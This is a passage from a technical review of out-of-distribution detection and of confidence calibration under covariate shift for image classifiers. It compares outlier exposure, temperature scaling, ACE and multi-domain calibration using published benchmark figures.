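Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and 300,000 random images as auxiliary outliers, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC over six outlier sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. They then used larger photographs and 50-layer networks, with auxiliary outliers from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, about 15 million photographs from Flickr. The table gives AUROCs with the largest logit as the score. The unseen classes are divided into an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is closer to the training classes.

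| Test outliers | No outliers in training | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen ImageNet classes, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| Unseen ImageNet classes, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Unseen bird species, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Unseen bird species, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |

Training on fifteen million varied photographs made detection worse in every row of the table, so size and diversity are evidently not enough. Wang, Vaze and Han found that the nearest neighbours of test outliers in feature space were auxiliary outliers in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but often weren't in the large-scale ones. At both scales, the AUROC fell as the distance between auxiliary and test outliers grew. So auxiliary sets seem to have succeeded on small benchmarks partly because they happened to cover the test outliers.

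A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows how detection depends on the choice of training outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra outlier class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.

Overlap can also enter through pre-training, the earlier training of a network on a large general collection. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply when the pre-training data included the collection from which the test outliers came, while accuracy on ID images hardly changed. Anyone who tests a detector built on a pre-trained network therefore needs to check whether the test outliers were new to the network.

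One proposed remedy is to extend the auxiliary set. Wang, Fang and colleagues trained on the worst outliers they could find within a fixed distance of the real auxiliary ones. This reduced false positives on the CIFAR benchmarks by 2 to 13 percentage points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. In a later comparison, however, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *AOE*) measured a lower AUROC for this method than for ordinary outlier exposure in three of four CIFAR tests.

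### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues propose keeping the auxiliary outliers but changing the training target. Suppose a network that knows cats, dogs and trucks receives a school bus as an outlier. The uniform target treats the bus as equally similar to all three classes. This erases relations that the network has learned, which their analysis suggests reduces the separation between ID inputs and outliers. Their method instead divides the network's own logits for the bus by a temperature learned during training, and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. If the logits are 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, the network's original probability for truck is 0.94. A temperature of 4 gives a target of 0.54 for truck, 0.26 for dog and 0.20 for cat.

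The comparison includes methods that use no outliers, such as T2FNorm, which changes how the classifier trains but needs only ID data. "Near" outliers resemble the ID classes, while "far" ones, such as textures, differ more obviously. All figures are AUROCs.

| ID data and outliers | Plain confidence, no outliers | T2FNorm, no outliers | Outlier exposure | With softened targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
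| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 79.8% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 82.7% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, far | 90.1% | 93.4% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Training on outliers helped most with near outliers on the CIFAR sets. On far outliers, T2FNorm matched or beat ordinary outlier exposure in all three cases without training on outliers. On the ImageNet classes, outlier exposure was worse than plain confidence at detecting far outliers. The auxiliary outliers there were photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which may have done little to help the detector recognize textures.

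A softened target can also help detection even when it is wrong for calibration. For a school bus, a target of 0.54 for truck is too high for calibration, since a school bus is not a truck. But a detector only has to rank the bus below real trucks, so training on that target can still help.

### When can a detector learn from ID data alone?

Theorists have asked whether a detector could in principle be trained without outliers. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more labelled ID examples, approaches the performance of the best available detector for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a permitted set. If that set is unrestricted, detection is not learnable.

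For example, suppose a few of the training photographs are too dark for anyone to tell what they show. At one company, every outlier is a sharp picture of a giraffe, so the best detector accepts dark photographs. At another, the outliers are dark pictures of giraffes that greatly outnumber the dark pictures of cats and dogs, so the best detector rejects dark photographs. Both companies have the same ID training data, so the same algorithm produces the same detector for both, and it must be wrong at one of them.

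Detection from ID data alone therefore needs assumptions about how outliers may differ from ID inputs. Fang and colleagues published conditions for learnability in 2022. Wang, Fang and colleagues call those conditions strong and give this as one reason for adding auxiliary outliers. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability under two measures, the expected loss and the area under the curve. It concludes that detection is learnable in some scenarios, but that there may be no single algorithm that works in all of them.

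Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish two standards from learning theory. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every case in the permitted set, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary sample size vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the second, weaker standard, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for the learnable cases. Under that standard, however, the number of examples needed can depend on a distribution the developer doesn't know, so the developer may not be able to tell in advance how many will be enough.

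### What an unlabelled mixture adds

A classifier in use constantly receives unlabelled inputs, and some of them are the outliers it should detect. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use these inputs called SAL, for "Separate And Learn". SAL selects candidate outliers from the unlabelled inputs, then trains an OOD classifier on those candidates and the labelled ID data. Du and colleagues prove that this selection can have small error rates, and that the resulting classifier then performs well on new inputs.

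Unlike web pictures, these outliers come from the target distribution, so they should resemble the outliers that arrive later. The guarantee requires separability: outliers must differ from ID inputs in some way the filter can measure. The filter would fail, for example, on a dark giraffe that looks just like a dark dog.

The share of outliers in the data also matters. Suppose a filter picks out 90% of the outliers and, by mistake, 5% of the ID inputs. If 10% of 10,000 uploaded pictures are outliers, it collects 900 outliers and 450 ID pictures. If only 1% are outliers, it collects 90 outliers and 495 ID pictures, so most of what the detector learns to reject is ID data.

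Unlike calibration, SAL doesn't require knowing whether the classifier was right about an unlabelled input. Unlabelled data can't provide that information without further assumptions, as a later section explains.

### The price in accuracy on shifted inputs

Outlier exposure slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary test images, but it has a much larger drawback that this accuracy doesn't show. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on the 200 ImageNet classes.

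Li and colleagues trained two 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one in the standard way and one with outlier exposure. The outliers came from TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet photographs in 597 classes, and each training step used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 256 outliers. They then tested both networks under covariate shift. Two test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain photographs of the same classes from other sources. The third, CIFAR-10-C, applies 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression.

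Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on the shifted images by more than 10%, averaged over three training runs. It improved detection of most semantic outliers, but not of handwritten digits.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs, and a blurred dog may resemble those inputs more than it resembles a clean CIFAR-10 dog. The prediction can still be correct when all ten class probabilities are close to 0.1, since "dog" can have the highest probability at 0.11. But a small disturbance can then change which class has the highest probability.

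Some of the loss may be specific to these datasets. STL-10, much of CINIC-10 and the auxiliary outliers all come from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to give low confidence to anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph. This overlap can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, which contains only altered CIFAR-10 images.

Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar drawback at a larger scale, using a measure they call outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a success when the system accepts an input and classifies it correctly, or rejects an OOD input that the classifier would have got wrong. With plain confidence as the score, a standard network averaged 0.661 over all thresholds, while a network exposed to the Flickr photographs averaged 0.623.

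A developer can avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a separate network on the outliers to act as the detector. The detector may still reject blurred dog images that the classifier labels correctly, but its threshold is easy to change, whereas undoing outlier exposure means going back to the earlier network.

Other researchers have tried to get both abilities from one network. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, train on an unlabelled mixture of ID inputs, covariate-shifted inputs and semantic outliers. They require the network to place labelled ID examples well inside the region it accepts, which leaves room for blurred versions of the same classes. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, reports that even minor noise can badly damage the accuracy of classifiers trained with leading detection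 methods. It traces the problem to a single measure of uncertainty that has to be high for giraffes and low for blurred dogs. Its method separates uncertainty about whether an input is familiar from overall uncertainty about the class, and raises only the first on outliers.

### Should a classifier answer or reject a shifted input?

Both of those methods assume that a network should classify covariate-shifted inputs and reject only inputs from unseen classes. The usual split between calibration tests and detection tests fits that assumption. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain this split in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by noting that shifted inputs keep their original labels, so researchers can measure calibration error on them.

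Li and colleagues similarly argue that many users would rather have a classifier that copes with noisy images, or with images from another hospital, than one that only flags them. They add that designers build networks to give the same prediction when, for example, an object moves within the picture, so using those predictions to detect such changes works against the design.

The two kinds of shift are easy to mix up. One of Li and colleagues' examples of failed detection is a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it on sentence pairs from image captions, and 95.6% of those pairs passed a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary pairs pass. But the caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so a user would want them to pass if the model judges them correctly.

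Anthony, Liang and colleagues argue the opposite in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (February 2026). They say some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed by hiding, distorting or removing the visual cues that a decision depends on, even though the list of classes has not changed. In their view, a classifier should not try to generalise to such inputs, and a detector should flag them even when the classifier gives the right answer, because it may be right by coincidence.

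Their main example is a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. They trained it on images free of ink, rulers and colour charts, then tested it on images that doctors had marked with ink. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink.

Detection was not a reliable safeguard, because the loss of accuracy across ink colours correlated only weakly with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink ($r = 0.39$). The AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black. That figure is uncertain because only 22 images had red ink alone, but the researchers found the same tendency with colour charts, including when they recoloured the charts digitally and changed nothing else in the image.

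These results show that ink can seriously reduce accuracy, but that doesn't prove the task has become ill-posed. When the ink is beside a lesion, all the medical evidence is still visible, and a classifier trained on ink-marked images might learn to ignore the ink. Ink across the lesion may hide evidence that no training could recover. Anthony and colleagues accept that covariate shifts range from harmless to disabling and that there is no universal definition of the boundary.

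Good calibration would not be enough either. If 80% of lesions are benign and ink completely covers one, a classifier that answers "benign" with a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on such images. But its answer uses no evidence about this patient, and a doctor would probably prefer a request for a new photograph.

A developer has to decide this before choosing auxiliary outliers. If the outlier set includes ink-marked images, the network learns to assign low confidence to all of them, including those it could have classified. Without them, it may make a confident prediction even when the ink hides the lesion. The developer needs ink-marked images labeled with diagnoses to find out which ones the classifier can handle.

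## Is held-out data from the training distribution enough to calibrate for a shift?

Developers usually fit a calibrator on labelled examples held out from the training data, because they already have those labels. This works well for inputs from the same distribution. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments that fitted dozens of calibrators on one part of a dataset and tested them on another part. The main open question in this setting was which calibrator to choose, and smooth functions did better than those that sort predictions into bins.

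Under covariate shift, held-out data from the training distribution usually isn't enough. It shows how accurate the classifier is on familiar inputs, and a shift can change that accuracy. A calibrator fitted to this data then gives the right confidence only if the classifier's logits change to match the new accuracy. This can happen under mild shifts, but it mostly hasn't under the larger shifts researchers have tested.

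### What happens on shifted inputs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) gave the first large demonstration in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They fitted a temperature on clean held-out images, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the resulting 80 test sets.

| Test images | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
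|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped in every row, but a quarter of the CIFAR-10 sets still had an ECE above 18%. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, did better without any new data. This is probably because the networks disagree more about distorted images, which lowers their average confidence. So the training data can produce better confidences under shift than a single temperature-scaled network gives. But like temperature scaling, an ensemble doesn't ensure that confidence matches accuracy on shifted inputs.

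Calibrating on held-out data can make calibration worse under a shift. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to predict clicks on online adverts, and simulated a shift by replacing some of the category codes in each example with random ones. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.7% without temperature scaling and 11.3% with it.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that, unlike distortion, leaves the photographs looking normal. Their networks learned broad categories, such as dog or bird, from some subtypes and were then tested on other subtypes of the same categories. This is a covariate shift, like the unfamiliar kinds of fish in Jaeger and colleagues' test.

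One of their datasets, built from ImageNet, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in the training data and 3,872 new ones for testing. Another comes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Its categories are 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in the training data and as many new ones for testing. Su and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out photographs of the seen subtypes. These are their results for a 50-layer network:

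| Test photographs | Accuracy | Confidence before calibration | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, seen subtypes | 91.0% | 93.4% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet categories, unseen subtypes | 60.7% | 82.3% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| iNaturalist orders, seen species | 76.2% | 86.6% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| iNaturalist orders, unseen species | 63.6% | 82.9% | 19.3% | 8.3% |

The calibrator was effective on the seen subtypes but left an ECE of 17.8% on the unseen subtypes of the ImageNet categories. It helped more with the unseen species, lowering the ECE by 11.0 points, from 19.3% to 8.3%. However, that network had also been overconfident about seen species, and correcting this lowered their ECE by 8.9 points. Most of the gain on unseen species therefore probably came from the same correction, not from an adjustment to the shift.

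A more flexible calibrator doesn't solve the problem. Su and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class. It did worse than temperature scaling on unseen subtypes in three of their four main datasets. Several calibrators for classifiers that label the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, compute a separate temperature for each node, but they learn to do so from data with the same distribution as the test graph. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that they all fail as ordinary temperature scaling does once the target distribution shifts.

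In *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling gave no benefit under shift. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They did this for four datasets of satellite and aerial images, fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, and then added artificial clouds to the test images. At the middle of five severity levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed the ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general-purpose encoders.

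The clean images gave the calibrator almost nothing to correct, because their average ECE was already below 4%. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents its own uncertainty. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. Some of the cloudy images may have been too obscured for anyone to classify, which could justify the low accuracy but not the high confidence.

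Held-out data can also push confidence in the wrong direction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for chest X-ray classifiers on the CheXpert dataset and applied them to MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital. The classifiers were underconfident on CheXpert, so the temperatures were all below 1, between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, the effect on ECE was mixed, and the classifiers became more confident in their wrong predictions. A temperature below 1 raises confidence in every prediction, including wrong ones, so that increase doesn't by itself show worse calibration. But if a classifier is already overconfident at the new hospital, a temperature below 1 makes it more overconfident.

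### How the labels determine the temperature

Temperature scaling fails in this way because of what the fitting procedure matches. Write $\beta = 1/T$, and let $z_{i,k}$ be the logit of class $k$ for calibration example $i$, whose true class is $y_i$. The negative log-likelihood of the $n$ calibration examples is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\beta z_{i,y_i} + \log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{i,k}}\right].$$

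To find the minimum, we differentiate with respect to $\beta$ and set the result to zero. The first term gives the true class's logit with a minus sign. The second gives the average of the logits, weighted by the rescaled probabilities $q_{i,k} = e^{\beta z_{i,k}} / \sum_j e^{\beta z_{i,j}}$. The condition is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} q_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}.$$

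Guo and colleagues state the same condition. The left side is the mean logit of the true class. The right side is the mean logit we would expect if the true classes occurred with the rescaled probabilities. $L$ is a convex function of $\beta$, so a temperature that satisfies the condition minimizes $L$.

The first section's artificial calibration set can serve as a check. It has 51 cats, 31 dogs and 18 horses, and every photograph has the logits 2, 1 and 0 for those classes. The mean logit of the true class is (51 × 2 + 31 × 1 + 18 × 0) / 100 = 1.33. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and the expected logit is 1.32, so the best temperature is very close to 2.

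Only the left side of the condition depends on the labels. The true class has the largest logit when the classifier is right and a smaller one when it is wrong, so the left side falls as errors become more common. For the two sides to be equal again, the right side has to fall too, which requires a higher temperature.

### The same logits with a different accuracy

Consider a classifier with two classes that gives every input a logit of 4 for the class it predicts and 0 for the other. Without calibration its confidence is 0.98. If its accuracy is $a$, the mean logit of the true class is $4a$. If its confidence after rescaling is $c$, the expected logit is $4c$. The condition then says simply that confidence must equal accuracy:

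$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/T}} = a, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{4}{\ln\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)}.$$

Suppose a two-class classifier's logits differ by 4 on every input, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but the classifier is right on only 90% of in-distribution inputs. The best temperature for held-out data from that distribution is 4 / ln 9 = 1.82, which lowers the confidence to 0.90. If the inputs then shift so that accuracy drops to 70% while the logits stay the same, the best temperature becomes 4 / ln(7/3) = 4.72. The calibrator still uses 1.82, so confidence stays at 0.90, which is 20 points too high.

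The ID temperature reduced overconfidence on the shifted inputs from 28 points to 20. It removed the 8 points already present on ID inputs but not the 20 that the shift added. A larger ID calibration set would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the temperature, 1.82.

The same pattern appears in Su and colleagues' networks. As a diagnostic, the researchers used labelled examples of the unseen subtypes to fit a temperature. It was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the seen subtypes, and it reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2% and 5%. A single temperature could therefore correct the average level of confidence, but the calibrator had lacked the right examples to fit it. The higher temperature raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10%, because it made the network underconfident about them.

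A developer could in principle use one temperature for seen subtypes and the other for unseen ones, but would need a detector that can tell them apart. Plain confidence separated them with an AUROC of 72.3% on the ImageNet categories and only 56.3% on the iNaturalist orders. At a threshold that flagged 5% of photographs of seen subtypes, it flagged 12% to 16% of photographs of unseen subtypes in the ImageNet-based datasets and 6% in iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than guessing.

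### Changing only the difficulty of the calibration set

In the two-class example, only accuracy changed. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) reports an experiment with real images that comes close to this. The paper defines a dataset's difficulty for a given classifier as the number of incorrect predictions divided by the number of correct ones. For a 152-layer network, the ImageNet calibration set had a difficulty of 0.2723, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79%.

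They then selected images from this set to make new calibration sets with more or fewer errors. The classifier and the ID test set stayed the same, and every calibration image came from the training distribution. Both temperature scaling and a spline calibrator worked well when the difficulty of the calibration set was close to its original value, but the ECE on the test set rose as the difficulty moved away from that value.

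So a calibrator can fail even when its calibration images look exactly like the test images, if the classifier's error rate differs between the two sets. In the two-class example, a temperature fitted where accuracy is 70% gives a confidence of 0.70, which is 20 points too low on a test set where accuracy is 90%.

Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be why calibrators fitted to in-distribution data fail under shift, since shifted test sets are usually harder. They also tested such calibrators on shifted versions of ImageNet. The figures below are for the same network, which had an ECE of 2.0% on ordinary test images after temperature scaling.

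| Shifted test set | Uncalibrated ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, "top images" (newly collected photographs) | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet-V2, "matched frequency" (newly collected photographs) | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| Artistic renditions | 17.9% | 10.5% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Photographs chosen because another network found them hard | 50.9% | 42.6% |

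Held-out data was enough for the "top images", where calibration was as good as on ordinary test images, but clearly not for sketches. Nobody can tell from the held-out data alone which case new inputs will resemble. To address this, Zou and colleagues mix a calibrator fitted on the ordinary set with one fitted on a much harder set, as the next section describes.

### What difficulty leaves out

Matching the difficulty of the target distribution is not always enough, and Zou and colleagues note that two distributions differ in much more than difficulty. In their experiment, they changed the number of errors but kept the same kinds of images. Removing correct predictions at random raises the odds of an error by the same factor at every confidence level. A new scanner or a cloudy sky may instead cause errors mostly at high confidence.

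A shift can also change the logits, so two shifted sets with the same accuracy can need very different temperatures. Suppose that blur reduces the two-class classifier's accuracy to 70% but also shrinks the gap between its logits from 4 to 1.54. The ID temperature of 1.82 then gives a confidence of 0.70, which matches the accuracy. A set of unfamiliar subtypes with the same accuracy but an unchanged gap of 4 would need a temperature of 4.72.

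Su and colleagues corrupted photographs of the subtypes seen in training with noise, blur and other distortions until accuracy had fallen as much as it did on the unseen subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered the network's confidence by 17.3 points, while the unseen subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. Calibrating for new subtypes on equally difficult corrupted photographs would therefore probably give a temperature that is too low.

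With more than two classes, the best temperature also depends on which class was correct when the classifier was wrong. In the earlier example, the network gives every photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, and 51 of 100 photographs show cats. If the other 49 all show dogs, the mean logit of the true class is 1.51, and the best temperature is about 1.2. If they all show horses, the mean is 1.02, and the best temperature is about 33. Confidence is 0.62 with the dogs and 0.34 with the horses, although accuracy is 51% in both cases. Neither confidence matches the accuracy, because the negative log-likelihood depends on how the probability is divided among all three classes, and one temperature can't fit errors that all fall in a single class.

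Finally, assigning a single difficulty to a whole dataset can hide large differences between its classes. In the ImageNet-based dataset, the training photographs covered 117 subtypes of dog but only three of big cat. On unseen subtypes, accuracy was 96.0% for dogs and 5.3% for big cats, with ECEs of 2.2% and 80.6% before calibration. A temperature high enough to correct the network's overconfidence about big cats would make it badly underconfident about dogs, and a temperature fitted to the average would leave both poorly calibrated.

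More varied training data seems to reduce the problem before any calibration. Su and colleagues trained networks on one to four subtypes per category while keeping the number of photographs per category fixed. The difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes fell from 30.6 points with one subtype to 22.6 with four. Much of this came from better classification, since accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26.1% to 45.8%. With four subtypes, ECE on unseen subtypes was still 25.8%.

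## Which altered or multi-domain data makes a calibrator hold up under shift?

Under covariate shift, a calibrator fitted on ordinary held-out data often fails because the classifier makes more errors on the new inputs than on the calibration set. One remedy is to calibrate on harder examples of the same classes. A developer can add noise to labelled photographs of dogs, or collect photographs of dogs from another source, and still measure how often the classifier is right, because the correct label is still "dog".

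Researchers have tried adding noise to the calibration images, over-sampling the classifier's mistakes, collecting labelled data from several sources, and setting each input's temperature by its distance from the training data. Each method has to assume something about the shift, since the developer rarely knows which shift will occur.

### Adding noise to the calibration images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to every pixel of the calibration images and keep the labels. They first measure the classifier's accuracy on the clean images, then choose ten evenly spaced accuracies between that level and random guessing. For each, they search for the noise strength that lowers the classifier to that accuracy. They combine the ten resulting versions of the images into a new calibration set, which works with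 any ordinary calibrator.

If a ten-class classifier gets 91% of clean images right, the ten target accuracies are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%, which average 50.5%. The new set has about one error for every correct prediction, compared with about one for every ten correct predictions in the clean set.

The researchers tested this on shifts they had not used for calibration. They rotated, moved, sheared and zoomed CIFAR-10 images, and applied 19 corruptions such as blur and snow to ImageNet images. The table gives the mean ECE for five of their eleven networks. Isotonic regression calibrates by fitting a non-decreasing function to the classifier's probabilities.

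| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling, clean set | Temperature scaling, noisy set | Isotonic regression, clean set | Isotonic regression, noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
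| ImageNet, MobileNetv2 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 18.1% | 4.6% |

The noisy set improved isotonic regression for all eleven networks. It made temperature scaling worse for two of the seven ImageNet networks, although the paper describes the noisy set as better for every network. With temperature scaling, VGG19's ECE doubled.

Random noise also worked better than more realistic damage. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 5.3% when fitted on images with random noise and 10.2% when fitted on images with speckles, blur, spatter and oversaturated colours, according to the paper's supplementary material. The researchers conclude that random noise represents shifts in general, but the difficulty of the noisy images may explain the result just as well. They made the noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing and, where possible, did the same with the test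 transformations, so the classifier's error rates on the calibration and test sets were probably similar.

Fitting a calibrator on the noisy set can worsen calibration on ordinary inputs. Temperature scaling fitted this way left the classifier about as badly calibrated on clean images as no calibration at all, while isotonic regression kept its low error. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues suggest that a single temperature isn't flexible enough to suit both clean and very noisy images.

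Flexibility can't be the whole explanation. When Zou and colleagues tried the same method with a 152-layer network on ImageNet, ECE on clean test images rose from 2.0% to 5.8% with temperature scaling, but from 0.9% to 8.2% with the more flexible spline calibrator. A spline whose only input is the raw confidence must give a clean photograph and a noisy one the same calibrated confidence if both have a raw confidence of 0.8, even if the classifier is right more often on the clean ones.

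### Over-sampling the classifier's mistakes

Zou and colleagues proposed the adaptive calibrator ensemble (ACE), which changes only the proportion of errors in the calibration data and leaves the images unaltered. It needs a labelled ID calibration set and some unlabelled inputs from the target distribution.

The ordinary calibration set serves as the easy set. For the hard set, the developer keeps every image that the classifier got wrong and a random sample of those it got right, by default one correct prediction for every ten errors. On ImageNet, the easy set had 25,000 images and the hard set 5,885, which works out at about 5,350 errors and 535 correct predictions. The developer fits one calibrator on each set and mixes their outputs:

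$$z_{\text{cal}} = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on target inputs}}{\text{average confidence on the easy set}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{easy}}$ and $z_{\text{hard}}$ are the logits after each calibrator has rescaled them. With temperature scaling, this is the same as using a single temperature $T$ with

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

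Suppose the temperature is 1.25 on the easy set and 5 on the hard set. If average confidence is 0.80 on the easy set and 0.60 on the target inputs, $\alpha$ is 0.75. Then $1/T$ is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so the temperature is 1.54. On inputs like those in the easy set, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the temperature stays close to the ordinary calibrator's 1.25.

The table compares ECEs for the 152-layer network with a spline calibrator. The shifts are natural, meaning nobody produced them by corrupting ImageNet images.

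| Test images | Ordinary calibration set | Noisy calibration set | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet-V2, "top images" | 1.3% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, "matched frequency" | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Artistic renditions | 13.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 19.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Photographs chosen because another network found them hard | 45.4% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

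The noisy set improved calibration under the three larger shifts but worsened it under the two milder ones. ACE improved calibration in every shifted row without worsening it on ordinary photographs. Across three calibrators and six shifted test sets, ACE lowered the ECE in 15 of 18 cases. The gains were smaller with temperature scaling, where the ECE on sketches fell from 15.8% to 10.4%.

The target inputs don't have to arrive all at once, since ACE worked about as well when the researchers computed $\alpha$ from batches of 64 or more. The ratio of ten errors to one correct prediction is a rule of thumb, and the best ratio varied across test sets. For CIFAR-10 the researchers used nine to one, the average ratio from guessing at random among ten classes.

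### What if the classifier stays confident while it is wrong?

ACE doesn't measure accuracy on the target inputs, and uses a drop in average confidence as the sign that accuracy has fallen. In the previous section's two-class example, accuracy falls from 90% to 70% while the logits stay the same. Average confidence doesn't change, so $\alpha$ is 1 and ACE uses only the ordinary calibrator. This leaves confidence 20 points too high.

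ACE can also make an unnecessary correction. When blur shrank the logits in that example, the ordinary temperature already gave the right confidence, 0.70. But average raw confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.82, so $\alpha$ is 0.84. If half the predictions on the hard set are wrong, as with guessing between two classes, the hard-set calibrator gives each class a probability of one half. The mixture then has a temperature of 2.17 and a confidence of 0.67, 3 points too low.

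Real classifiers are usually in between. On Su and colleagues' unseen subtypes of ImageNet categories, confidence fell about a third as much as accuracy. In that case, the formula would set $\alpha$ at about 0.88 and leave most of the weight on the ordinary calibrator.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that ACE may help little when confidence doesn't reflect the shift, as with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters inputs to mislead the classifier. Their $\alpha$ was close to the best possible value for the test set on a mild shift, but further from it on the sketches and the hard photographs.

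### Predicting a temperature from several labelled domains

A developer with labelled data from several domains, such as different hospitals, cameras or types of corruption, can measure how accuracy and confidence change between them. Pooling the domains and fitting one temperature can hide large errors. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, using corrupted ImageNet images and a 50-layer network. The ECE averaged 5.8% across the individual domains but was only 1.1% on the pooled images, because overconfidence in some domains cancelled underconfidence in others.

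Multi-domain temperature scaling predicts a temperature for each input instead:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature on the labelled examples from each domain.
2. Run every example through the classifier and record its features from the layer before the logits.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts a domain's temperature from the features of its examples.
4. For a new input, compute the features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

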